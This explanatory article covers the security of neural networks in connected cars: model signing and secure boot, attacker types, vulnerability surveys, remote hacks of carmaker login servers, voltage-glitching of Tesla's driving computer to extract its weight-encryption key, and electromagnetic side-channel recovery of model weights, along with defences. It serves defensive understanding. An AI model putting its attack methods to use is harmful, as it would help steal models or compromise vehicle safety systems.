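# Secure inference and validated software updates for AI in connected vehicles

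## What AI runs in a connected car, and who might attack it?

A connected car keeps a radio link to its maker, usually over the mobile phone network. It sends position and diagnostic data over this link and receives commands, maps and new software. Many connected cars also run neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called model weights, that are learned in training. These networks find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images, choose a path, watch the driver's eyes and answer spoken questions. Running a trained network on new input, such as a camera frame, is called inference. Inference for driving happens on board because a car that has to brake for a child cannot wait for a reply from a data centre, and because the car has to keep working when a tunnel blocks the signal.

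Secure inference means keeping such a network unaltered, and often secret, while it runs. Update validation covers the checks on the network that replaces it. Carmakers send new networks to cars after sale by radio, as over-the-air (OTA) updates, so a car in its third year may be using a driving network that did not exist when the car was built. The car must be able to verify that the new file comes from its maker, and the maker needs evidence that the new network drives safely before a few hundred thousand cars install it.

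### The computers

For decades, carmakers added each new function by adding a small computer, called an electronic control unit (ECU), to run one thing, such as the brakes or a window. The most advanced cars may hold more than 100 ECUs, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026). ECUs exchange messages over shared wiring, commonly a controller area network (CAN) bus. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a network typically trusts every device on it, so anyone who connects a device can send commands.

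That layout is giving way to a more central one. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes zonal controllers, each serving the sensors and motors in one part of the car, that pass their data to a central high-performance computer. This computer runs the perception and driving models. Its core is a system on a chip, which *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025) describes as a single piece of silicon that combines ordinary processors, communication interfaces and AI accelerators. An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, whose circuits suit the multiplications and additions of a neural network. It may be a GPU (graphics processor) or an NPU (neural processing unit). When NVIDIA announced a developer kit for its DRIVE AGX Thor chip, it said the chip could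 perform up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about four times the 254 trillion of the older Orin.

Two more computers in the car matter for security. The infotainment system, or head unit, runs the screen, navigation and voice assistant, often on Android. The telematics unit holds the modem that receives remote commands. Outside the car, the connected system includes the owner's phone app and the maker's cloud platforms, the servers that handle remote commands, logins and OTA updates. Wang and colleagues report that a car connects to 5.1 such platforms on average.

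### Which models can move the car

Liotou and colleagues divide a conventional driving system into successive stages of detection, positioning, mapping, motion planning and vehicle control. In the detection stage, perception networks turn images, radar echoes and laser measurements into a list of objects and lanes. Planning software, which may be a neural network, uses this list to pick a path, and control software converts the path into steering angle and brake pressure. An end-to-end model replaces most of these stages with one network that turns camera images into a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds. The Chinese carmaker XPeng describes such a model, TuringPAI-Drive, in *TuringPAI* (2026).

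| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Can it move the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera, radar and laser data | Objects, lanes, free space | Indirectly: planning software acts on its output |
| End-to-end driving | The same, often with speed and route | A trajectory | Yes, through the control software |
| Driver monitoring | Images from a cabin camera | Where the driver looks, signs of drowsiness | No, but it can decide whether driving assistance stays on |
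| Speech and language | Voice, text, sometimes images | Answers, and commands to functions that the maker has opened to it | Normally not, though it may set the destination |

Driver monitoring is a greater concern than the "no" suggests. If a car allows hands-free driving only while its camera detects that the driver is watching the road, a monitor that wrongly reports attention removes the safeguard that hands-free driving depends on.

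Language models can also help drive the car. A vision-language-action model is a language model that takes in images and outputs movements, and XPeng's driving model has a vision-language model as its backbone. NVIDIA offers a single software kit for in-car conversation, driver and passenger monitoring, and vision-language-action models. One chip may therefore run both the voice assistant that suggests a charging stop and the network that steers, separated only by software and some features of the chip. Sghaier and colleagues describe the general risk that an attacker gets into a component with few privileges, such as infotainment, and works from there towards a safety-critical one, such as collision avoidance.

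### From the training run to the first drive

Training takes place in a data centre and ends in a file of weights, each typically a 16- or 32-bit number. The car's computer is far weaker than the machines that produced the file, so engineers compress it. The main method is quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. In the simplest 8-bit scheme one layer of the network gets one scale factor $s$, and a whole number $q$ between −127 and 127 replaces each weight $w$:

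$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{127}$$

The car then computes with $s \cdot q$ in place of $w$. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, the scale is about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 31, which stands for 0.1220. A single outlier of 5 in the same layer makes the scale ten times coarser, so 0.1234 becomes 3, which stands for 0.1181, and the error rises from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. To limit this error, newer software gives each small block of weights its own scale. NVIDIA lists the technique among the improvements in TensorRT 10, its compiler for neural networks.

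Engineers accept such errors to gain speed. A language model reads nearly all its weights from memory for each word or piece of a word it produces. Seven billion weights at 16 bits take up 14 gigabytes, and reading them once at Thor's memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second takes 51 milliseconds, compared with 13 milliseconds at 4 bits.

XPeng's engineers used quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the weights settle on values that still work after rounding. They then compiled the network into instructions for NVIDIA's Orin-X chip. *TuringPAI* compares four compiled versions. TensorRT produced a 32-bit version, a 16-bit version and one that mixed 32-bit with 8-bit numbers, while XPeng's own XNRT produced one that mixed 16-bit with 8-bit numbers. The engineers measured both delay and numerical fidelity, since a fast version is of little use if its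 outputs have drifted. In the car, the system generates 12 trajectories a second on one of the two Orin-X chips. At 100 km/h, the car travels 2.3 metres between trajectories. The published delays for the four versions cover only the vision and language parts on the GPU, and exclude data transfers and the part that produces the movement, so they don't represent the car's reaction time.

The deployed artefact is the compiler's output, the form of the model that the car runs. Many of its weights differ slightly from those of the trained model, and the compiler may have merged or rearranged the operations. Tests of the trained model therefore give only indirect evidence about the artefact.

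Before release, the maker computes a hash of the artefact, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The commonly used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The maker then computes a digital signature from the hash and a private key that only the maker should hold. The car carries the matching public key and can use it to check that the holder of the private key approved this exact file. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement, because an attacker who substitutes their own key can sign any file and the car will accept it. The signature is evidence only of the file's origin, so a badly trained model with a valid signature still passes the check.

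The signed package goes to a cloud platform and from there by radio to the car, where update software checks the signature and writes the artefact to storage. The new software does not run until the driving computer next starts and begins a process called secure boot. A small program that the chip's manufacturer made unchangeable checks the signature of the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The carmaker decides whether the chain also covers the model's weights. If it stops at the operating system, someone who can write to the storage can change the model after the update software has checked its signature.

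To run the model for the first time, the driving computer decrypts the artefact, if the maker encrypted it, and copies the weights into memory that the accelerator can read. The weights are normally unencrypted there, so an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to copy them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a part of the processor whose memory the main operating system can neither read nor change. TEEs have long protected small secrets such as keys, but a driving model is much harder to protect because it takes up several gigabytes and has to work with an accelerator many times a second.

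A car's exposure to attack also depends a good deal on whether debugging access is disabled. NVIDIA supplies its car operating system in a development version, with console, remote login and debugging tools, and in a production version that disables them. Wang and colleagues found that some manufacturers keep debugging ports open in infotainment systems because it makes maintenance easier.

### What is worth protecting

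Keeping the weights secret matters mostly to the maker. They are the result of expensive data collection and training, and a rival who copies them gets that result for the price of a car. Theft can also become a safety problem, because the thief can spend as long as they like searching a private copy for inputs that confuse the model.

Integrity matters to everyone on the road. The model's weights, and the code that supplies its inputs and acts on its outputs, should be the versions the maker approved. A driver would struggle to notice unapproved changes, because an altered driving model may behave normally on every trip but one.

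A driving model's output must be timely as well as correct. *FlashDrive* (2026) combines several speed-ups, including quantization, for a vision-language-action driving model. On a workstation graphics card, they raised the model's rate from 1.4 decisions a second to 6.6, with a delay of 151 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, the car would travel about 4 metres between decisions instead of 20. An attacker who keeps the AI accelerator or its memory busy could cancel much of such a gain without reading or changing any weights. A poorly designed defence could do the same, because encryption and checking also take time.

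A connected car's sensor data can expose the private lives of people in and around it. Cameras point at the street and at the driver, microphones pick up conversation, and the car logs where it has been. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) describes a leak, revealed in December 2024, from the cloud service to which electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas uploaded their data. For several months, anyone on the internet could have reached data from about 800,000 of these cars, including their precise positions and the owners' home addresses. Srijita Basu, the first author of the 2025 study of car chips, warns in the same article that people can also trick voice assistants, like other AI systems, into revealing information.

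### Who might attack, and who holds the car

| Attacker | Likely aim | Does the attacker hold the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Paid features without paying, or a driver monitor that stops complaining | Yes, for years |
| Rival company | The weights and the design around them | Yes, it can buy one and take it apart |
| Remote criminal | Data to sell, cars to steal, a maker to blackmail | No |
| Insider or supplier | Money, revenge, or a favour for someone else | Not necessarily; this attacker handles code, training data or signing keys before the car does |
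| State | Tracking people, industrial espionage, sabotage in a conflict | When it wants to, and it can also work remotely or through a supplier |

An attacker who has possession of the car has unlimited time and can take it apart. They can study side channels, the information that a chip leaks through its power use, radio emission, timing or memory traffic. They can also use fault injection, which means disturbing the chip, for example with a brief drop in voltage, so that it makes an error they can exploit. Researchers with physical access to Tesla hardware have extracted secret keys from it. Most computer security assumes that the owner of a machine is on the defender's side. A carmaker that sells functions by subscription cannot assume this, because the paying customer can be an attacker and has the best access to the car.

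A physical attack usually compromises one car, unless that car shares a key with the rest of the fleet. A remote criminal starts with much less access but may reach every car that shares the same server and flaw. Car thieves often fall between the two, since they can get close to the car but have little time. Sghaier and colleagues mention the 2022 theft of a Toyota RAV4, in which the thieves used a JBL speaker to help attack the CAN bus.

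Insiders and suppliers can attack before any of the car's defences apply. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists what self-driving software takes from outside: open-source packages, third-party components, AI models and datasets. Anyone who tampers with one of these does so before the maker hashes and signs the artefact, so the signature will be valid. Sghaier and colleagues cite research in which poisoned training data let an attacker manipulate vehicle trajectory predictions without knowing the model's internals. Distribution is also vulnerable, and malware has already been delivered through a head unit's own updater.

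### Where researchers find the weaknesses

Nearly all of the public evidence concerns ordinary software, much of it outside the car. The most recent large study, by Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, was published in *Software Quality Journal* on September 12, 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. Basu's team sorted 413 automotive vulnerabilities dating from January 2022 to September 2024, mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database, by the software affected. External applications made up the largest share, 36.2 percent, followed by chips and embedded software at 23.5 percent and telematics at 14.8 percent, according to Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's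 weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a shift from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services around it, and Basu says the share of vulnerabilities in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade.

About 45 percent of the 413 vulnerabilities were rated high severity. The largest group came from coding, and the next largest from design. Separately, the team ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in their software or to develop it. The tools flagged 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers build into their own software. Some of these libraries appeared in several projects, so one flaw may affect many products.

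Wang and colleagues instead collected attacks that worked, which is in some ways more convincing. Between January 2023 and April 2024 they held eight competitions in China, with 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers and more than $340,000 in bounties. Teams had about 15 days, a car and its app, and no technical documentation. They had to repeat any successful attack on a second car of the same model to which they had no legitimate access. The competitions and researchers working outside them produced 890 reports, of which 649 were found to be distinct and reproducible on real vehicles.

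Of the 649 faults, 321 (49.5 percent) were outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. Another 297 were in the vehicle, and the remaining 31 were in the networks. Within the vehicle, the infotainment system had 208 faults, while driver-assistance systems, the gateway between the car's networks, and simple ECUs had 46 in total. The most common problem was missing or faulty access controls, including weak passwords, which accounted for 236 of the 649.

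Two of the 649 involved forged updates. This might be because cars check their updates well, or equally because a team with two weeks and no documentation looks for easier targets. We can't tell which from the figures. The data also don't help us assess attacks on the models themselves. The study covers software flaws, excludes some attack types because they concern autonomous-driving components, and has no category for a network's weights.

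All such counts measure what people looked for and then reported, which is only loosely connected with danger. The Gothenburg group's own *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) counts 1,663 vulnerabilities over a period that starts in 2018 and ends in the same month as the later study. Mitchell (2026), in *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2*, reports that the firm PCA Cyber Security counted 345 in the second quarter of 2026 alone, 161 of them of high severity. Compared with 413 in 33 months, that would be a ninefold rise in the rate. Some of the increase may be real, but the firm and the university may differ on what counts as part of a car, and PCA uses its own definition of high severity. The Gothenburg researchers also found that chip manufacturers differ in how frankly they report flaws, so a frank company can look worse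 than a secretive one.

The number of flaws that attackers have actually used is a better measure of danger. Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Basu also cautions that many reported flaws may not work remotely or give access to the driving controls, and that the study cannot show what share of cars an attacker could hack.

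### Two makers' customers behind one password

A flaw in systems outside the car can give an attacker access to it. In November 2026, Shah and Curry (2026) described in *Hacking Two Automakers* how, early that year, they had taken control of the servers that handle customer logins for two carmakers, whose names they withheld at the companies' request. From those servers they could have opened a valid session for any customer account in the affected systems. If the account had a connected car, the session gave the same access as the owner's app: the car's location and telemetry, the door locks, and remote starting and stopping of the engine. The servers handled customers in several regions, but they tested the full attack only on US accounts and vehicles.

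*Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) attributes the attack to an administration console that still accepted the default password from its documentation. Changing an account's login details did not log the owner out of the app, and the researchers could divert the app's notifications, so a victim might not have noticed the attack. Both makers fixed the flaw about two hours after it was reported and replaced the affected credentials.

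On the same day, Shah (2026) published a second case, from July 2026, in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*. It concerned an Australian system that, according to Mascellino, belongs to one of the same two makers. Starting from a number plate, an attacker could unlock the car. The attack also exposed customers' names, phone numbers and password hashes. Shah does not say whether the company has fixed the flaw. Neither post reports malicious use or says whether the researchers checked for it.

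In November 2024 the same pair found a similar flaw in Subaru's connected-car service. Curry recounts in *Hacking Subaru* that it gave access to every customer account in the United States, Canada and Japan, including a year of location history accurate to within five metres. Wang and colleagues mention a September 2024 flaw in Kia's system that an attacker could exploit using only a car's licence plate number.

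The functions Shah and Curry list as accessible from a session don't include steering, braking or software updates, and a car that checks signatures properly would refuse an unsigned model even from a server an attacker controls. How far an intruder can get once inside the car depends on how well its systems are isolated from one another. In 2015 researchers remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system and, from there, reached the steering, brakes and accelerator. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install a software fix.

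## How do carmakers keep a model secret, and how has that been broken?

A carmaker that wants to keep a driving model secret has to hide it inside a car it has sold. Usually, the carmaker encrypts the weights before sending them to the car, where they stay encrypted in storage until the driving computer loads the model. The carmaker then has to hide one short key instead of several gigabytes of weights, but the key has to be in the car too.

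Carmakers publish little about how they handle such keys, and outsiders have learned much of what they know by taking the computers apart. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, most of them from the Technical University of Berlin, reconstructed the protection in Hardware 4, the driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. The board holds two Tesla-designed chips. Each has 20 general-purpose processor cores, a GPU, a three-core accelerator and several small, separate processors, including one for security and one for safety.

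### Tesla's chain of keys

The weights arrive encrypted under a weight-encryption key. The car obtains and uses this key in five steps:

1. The main processor, which runs Linux and talks to the outside world, asks Tesla's server for the key.
2. The server encrypts the key for that one computer, signs the reply and sends it.
3. The safety processor checks the signature against a Tesla public key in its own firmware, then decrypts the weight-encryption key.
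4. With the security processor's help, it encrypts the key again, this time under a key unique to the chip, and the computer stores the result in flash memory.
5. When the model has to run, the safety processor loads the encrypted weights into memory reserved for the accelerator, recovers the weight-encryption key and decrypts the weights there.

The encryption in step 2 relies on elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics in which anyone can multiply a point by a number but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The car's computer has a private number $d$ and a public point $D = dG$, where $G$ is a point that everybody knows. For each reply the server picks a new random number $e$ and sends $E = eG$. Both sides can then calculate the same secret $S$:

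$$S = eD = dE$$

The server derives an encryption key from $S$. An eavesdropper sees $D$ and $E$, but would need $d$ or $e$ to get any further.

Step 4 binds the stored key to the chip. A thief who copies the flash memory into another computer gets nothing usable, because that computer has a different chip key. In step 5, the accelerator's reserved memory protects the weights roughly as a TEE protects other data. The main processor never handles the weights or their key in readable form, so an intruder who took over Linux would still not have the model.

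### How a drop in voltage got past secure boot

All of this works only if the small processors are running Tesla's software, which secure boot is supposed to guarantee. The security processor's unchangeable first program reads a root certificate from flash memory. The certificate contains the public key at the top of Tesla's chain of approval, and the program compares its hash with a value stored permanently in the chip. If they match, the program uses the certificate to check the next one, and so on down to the signature on the first replaceable piece of software.

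An attacker can put a different root certificate in flash memory and sign everything below it with their own keys. Every later signature is then valid, and only the hash comparison fails. Kühnapfel and colleagues attacked that comparison by fault injection, briefly lowering the security processor's supply voltage during start-up. If the drop was long enough to have an effect but too short to reset the system, the processor sometimes made an error and continued as if the hashes had matched. The researchers therefore didn't need to break any encryption or forge a Tesla signature.

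They automated the attempts at 33.38 a second, and 292 of 60,083 succeeded. That is one success in 206 attempts, or about one every six seconds, and the whole run would have taken half an hour. They tested one chip, so another might need more or less time. The six seconds also exclude preparation, which included removing components from the board and rewiring its power supply.

An attacker has to succeed only once to copy secrets. But the chip makes the comparison at every start, so running altered software in a car every day would mean leaving the equipment inside it.

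| Key | What it does | Could the researchers extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-encryption key | Decrypts the model | Yes |
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Yes |
| Flash storage key | Encrypts the computer's storage | Perhaps |
| The chip's root key and its own encryption keys | Protect or generate the other keys | Apparently not |

The difference is where the chip uses each key. The root key stays in the chip's cryptographic engine, which has key slots that software can tell the engine to use but cannot read. The weight-encryption key passes through the safety processor's ordinary memory in steps 3 to 5, and the security processor generates the board key in its own memory. Once the researchers controlled the software on these processors, they could read anything in that memory, including both keys.

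The researchers list the weight-encryption key as extractable and describe the weights as under threat, but their slides don't show a decrypted model. Anyone who had both the key and the encrypted file could recover the weights with ordinary decryption. Binding the key to a chip stops a key taken from one car's storage from working in another, but it does little against this kind of theft. Cars with the same software normally run the same model, so a thief needs to break into only one of them. The board key, by contrast, identifies a single computer, so someone who steals it could pose as that computer to Tesla's servers, but not as the rest of the fleet.

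### The same weakness in earlier computers

Tesla's computers of 2016 and 2017 used an Nvidia chip, the Tegra X2, which Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai also put in infotainment systems. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked this chip on an Nvidia development board. The chip contained a hidden loader that Nvidia used for testing and had disabled in the chips it sold. A well-timed voltage drop re-enabled the loader, which then accepted unsigned code with the highest privileges. The first success took about eight hours of automated searching. After that, the attack worked in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. The team obtained the chip's permanent start-up program and the keys for decrypting the next stage.

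Nvidia repeated the experiment, confirmed the result and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. A maker can't do much for the older chips, because the flaw is in code built into the silicon.

In 2019, Tesla replaced the Nvidia chip with its own in Hardware 3. According to the test-equipment maker Keysight (2024), a security system in Tesla's chip controls secure boot and verifies the signatures of all later software. At the December 2023 conference of the CCC, a German hackers' association, the Berlin team reported that it had also defeated this system by voltage glitching and had extracted code, user data and the key that identifies the computer to Tesla.

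The attack on Hardware 4 was mostly the same. Kühnapfel and colleagues had to remove more components but found no new protection against it. Hardware 4 was already on sale by the end of 2023, too early for its designers to have learned from the Hardware 3 talk, but they could have learned from the 2021 paper or from smart card makers, who had been dealing with such faults since about 2000. The slides on Hardware 4 include no reply from Tesla. According to the slides, the opportunity for outside analysis is coming to an end.

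The problem extends beyond Tesla and Nvidia. Pozzobon (2023) reports an attack that used electromagnetic pulses on gateway computers from Volkswagen and BMW, without modifying the hardware. The Berlin team published a further paper, *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025). In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) say the team compromised all three subsystems of a connected electric car's computer, two by voltage glitches and one by an electromagnetic pulse. Breier and Hou put the price of equipment at tens of dollars for voltage glitching and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses.

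Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on car components. In seven, the attacker went through a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. They chose the ten for illustration, so the proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general, but the pattern matches Tesla's case, in which the attackers bypassed sound encryption.

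Part of the reason why carmakers leave such gaps may be the way they rate risk. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives three example methods for judging how feasible an attack is. Two of them always give the lowest rating to an attack that requires physical access. One considers nothing but the type of access. The other multiplies scores for access ($V$), complexity ($C$), the privileges needed ($P$) and the victim's involvement ($U$):

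$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

For physical access, $V$ is 0.20 and the product of the other three factors is at most 0.556, so $E$ cannot exceed 0.91. The method rates everything up to 1.05 as "very low", so an open debugging port that exposes a key shared by the whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside an independently evaluated security chip.

The third method can tell these cases apart, but its ratings are inconsistent. Breier and Hou found that it could give the same electromagnetic attack any of the four possible ratings, depending on whether the analyst assumed the attacker was the owner or a thief and whether someone had already published the technique.

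### What would make a fault less useful

Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend that designers use key slots wherever possible. Key slots would have kept the weight-encryption key out of readable memory, but they might not have kept the model secret. An attacker who controls the safety processor could make the engine decrypt the weights with the hidden key and write them somewhere readable. To prevent that, the hardware would have to restrict the engine's output to the accelerator's reserved memory, regardless of the software's instructions.

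It would be better still to prevent the fault from succeeding, and the simplest way is to make each important check more than once. If the chip compared the hashes twice, and the two faults were independent and each as hard to cause as the one in Hardware 4, an attacker would need about 206 × 206, or 42,000, attempts. At 33.38 attempts a second, that would take 21 minutes, which would hardly deter someone who owns the car. A third comparison would raise the time to three days. An attacker who could disturb something that all the comparisons depend on would need less time.

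Bittner and colleagues therefore recommend combining such checks with hardware that detects faults. A chip can monitor its own supply voltages and shut down when one drops suddenly, although it may miss drops of some shapes. Building the voltage regulators into the chip makes the supply harder to reach but does not protect against electromagnetic pulses.

A carmaker can also cover the board with tough resin and a metal shield without waiting for a new chip. This makes an attack harder, but the attacker can still move the chip to their own circuit board. Safety hardware doesn't replace these protections. Many car processors run each instruction on two cores and compare the results to catch random errors, but Breier and Hou cite a demonstration that faults can defeat even those certified to the highest safety level.

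### Reading weights from outside the chip

A thief may not need to run any code on the driving computer. A chip's circuits emit a faint electromagnetic signal as they switch, which depends slightly on the numbers they are processing. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this signal to recover weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano is a small relative of the Orin-X chips in XPeng's cars. The networks ran on code from TensorRT, one of the two compilers that XPeng compared.

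The attack exploits the way a processor adds up a long sum. A neuron multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds the products, and the chip has to do this in stages, each producing a partial sum:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

If the attacker knows the previous sum and the input, the weight is the only unknown, and they can try every possible value. Suppose the previous sum is 12 and the input is 3. A weight of 5 would make the next sum 27, and a weight of 4 would make it 24. In binary, going from 12 to 27 changes four digits and going from 12 to 24 changes two. Changing more digits takes more energy, so the two weights would produce signals of different strength.

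One recording is far too noisy to show which guess at a weight is right. Over hundreds of thousands of recordings with different inputs, the predictions from the right guess match the measured signal better than those from any other guess. The attacker then moves to the next weight.

The researchers gave the attacker several advantages. They assumed the attacker knew the network's layout and inputs, and had an identical board to practise on. They also removed the heat sinks and placed a probe next to the chip. In a car, the attacker would have to know exactly which numbers reached the network during each recording.

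Recording took ten days for the 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano and one day for the 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. Aligning the recordings took another day or two. The analysis then produced one 16-bit weight every six minutes, or one 8-bit weight every five. The team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on the Jetson Nano, and 316 from the first layer on the Orin Nano.

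A small image-recognition network might have five million weights. At five minutes each, a single computer working through them would need

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 25{,}000{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 48 \text{ years}$$

The work is easy to split between computers, so 100 of them would take about six months and 1,000 would take 17 days. A rival company or a state could afford that. But a language model with seven billion weights would take the same 1,000 computers 67 years.

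The deeper layers of the 8-bit network are harder to extract than the first, which the 48-year figure does not take into account. There the chip adds four products at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, and the number of possibilities rises from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues suggest using only recordings in which three of the four inputs are zero, which leaves one unknown weight. Zeros are common inside many networks because a widely used step replaces every negative number with zero. The team had not shown that this method works in the deeper layers, and concluded that extracting a whole model was beyond its own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded attacker.

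### Fewer recordings, and a metre of distance

BarraCUDA's targets used the GPU's general-purpose circuits. Larger networks rely mostly on Tensor Cores, circuits specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers. Tensor Cores do more calculations at once, which should hide the signal of any one. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) exploited this parallelism in *Kraken*. The chip multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same time, so they predicted the combined signal of all 16 instead of treating 15 as noise.

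On an Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. Recovering a weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, compared with up to three million in BarraCUDA's attack on the same type of board. A network uses the same weight several times during one run. When they combined data from three of these uses, they identified one weight after about 10,000 recordings.

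Kraken makes recording easier, but the researchers write that extracting a full model remains hard. They still had to choose inputs with zeros in the right places, which is harder with a language model because it converts each word into a fixed list of numbers before calculating anything. They estimate that recovering one weight from such a model could require searching up to $2^{44}$ (about 18 trillion) possibilities.

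A thief has far fewer secret weights to recover if a carmaker builds its voice assistant or driving model by adapting a public model with LoRA. This common method leaves the original weights, which an attacker can download, unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights with 2,048 rows and columns, the correction typically consists of two tables of 2,048 by 8, which together hold 32,768 numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the original table.

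Horvath and colleagues also tested whether the signal could be picked up from further away. They placed an antenna one metre from a desktop graphics card that was running a language model, with a pane of glass in between. After two million recordings, they tried to identify three weights, each from 5,106 candidates, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. This shows that information about the weights leaks that far. The researchers say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical, and an attacker in the next parking space could not copy a driving model this way.

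### The price of hiding the signal

Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users follow guidelines for preventing physical access. A data centre owner can do that, but a carmaker sells the hardware to customers, who then have physical access to it.

Metal shielding would block the signal at a distance, but it would add some material and make the computer heavier. It does little against someone who can open the computer and remove the shielding. The other defences change the calculation. Shuffling performs the multiplications in an unpredictable order, so the attacker can't tell which part of a recording belongs to which model weight. This probably slows the accelerator, since GPUs are fastest when they read memory in a regular pattern.

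Masking hides the numbers behind random ones. Instead of multiplying a weight $w$ by an input $x$, the chip picks a random number $r$ and calculates

$$w(x + r) - wr = wx$$

The attacker knows $x$ but not $r$, so cannot predict either product. The result is correct, but the chip has to multiply twice instead of once, and steps other than simple multiplications need further work. Horvath and colleagues warn that the loss of speed may be unacceptable in real-time systems, but they give no figure. If masking halved the rate of XPeng's model from 12 trajectories a second to 6, a car at 100 km/h would travel 4.6 metres between trajectories instead of 2.3.

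They also propose a defence that adds almost no overhead. Each neuron normally adds a constant, called a bias, at the end of its sum. If the chip starts from the bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together. For 16-bit networks, this raises the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. It does not work for the 8-bit networks they tested, because the running sum cannot hold the number format used for their biases. Carmakers favour 8-bit numbers for speed, so they would miss out on this protection.

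Hiding the weights does not necessarily hide the network's structure. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack on an accelerator that kept all its data in memory encrypted. The attacker watched only which addresses the chip read and wrote, and when. Each layer immediately reads the results the previous layer wrote, so the attacker could tell where one layer ended and the next began, and could work out each layer's dimensions from the size of each block. BarraCUDA assumes the attacker already knows this layout. To conceal it, a chip would have to add false memory traffic, which uses bandwidth the model needs.

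### What a thief can do with the model

A stolen model saves a rival the cost of training and gives an attacker a private copy to search for weaknesses. It can also reveal something about its training data. Mohammadi and colleagues list two ways of extracting this information from stolen parameters. In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a particular example was in the training set, typically by checking whether the model's confidence is higher for it than for similar examples. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data from the model and may recover, for instance, a recognisable face. These attacks are more worrying for a driver-monitoring network trained on cabin recordings than for one trained to find lane markings. The risk is greatest when a maker has fine-tuned a model on a small, sensitive collection.

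Some people break the protection for reasons other than theft. According to the CCC programme, the security that guards Tesla's models also keeps outsiders from camera and sensor recordings that could help them investigate crashes.

A carmaker that learns of a stolen key can encrypt the next version of the model with a new key, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. That copy stays useful to an attacker until the fleet has moved to a model that behaves differently enough, and a new version that starts from the old weights may share many of the old model's weaknesses.

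## Can a driving model run inside protected hardware and still react in time?

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 0.9 metres in that time. A driving model need not finish within a single frame. XPeng's produces only 12 trajectories a second, so at the same speed the car travels 2.3 metres between them. Any slowdown in the calculation increases that distance, and a tenfold slowdown would increase it to 23 metres.

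Tesla designed its own chip and could reserve memory in it for the accelerator, but a carmaker that buys its chips has to use the protection built into them. On chips with Arm processor cores, such as Nvidia's Orin, the usual starting point is TrustZone, Arm's long-established TEE.

### How TrustZone divides a chip

As *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains, TrustZone separates normal from secure use of the processor, memory and attached devices. A processor core runs Linux or Android and their apps in its normal state, and a small separate operating system with a few trusted programs in its secure state. It can switch states only by calling a monitor program with the highest privileges on the chip. One controller stops cores in the normal state from accessing secure memory. Another labels each device, such as an accelerator, as secure or normal, which determines which software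 can send it commands.

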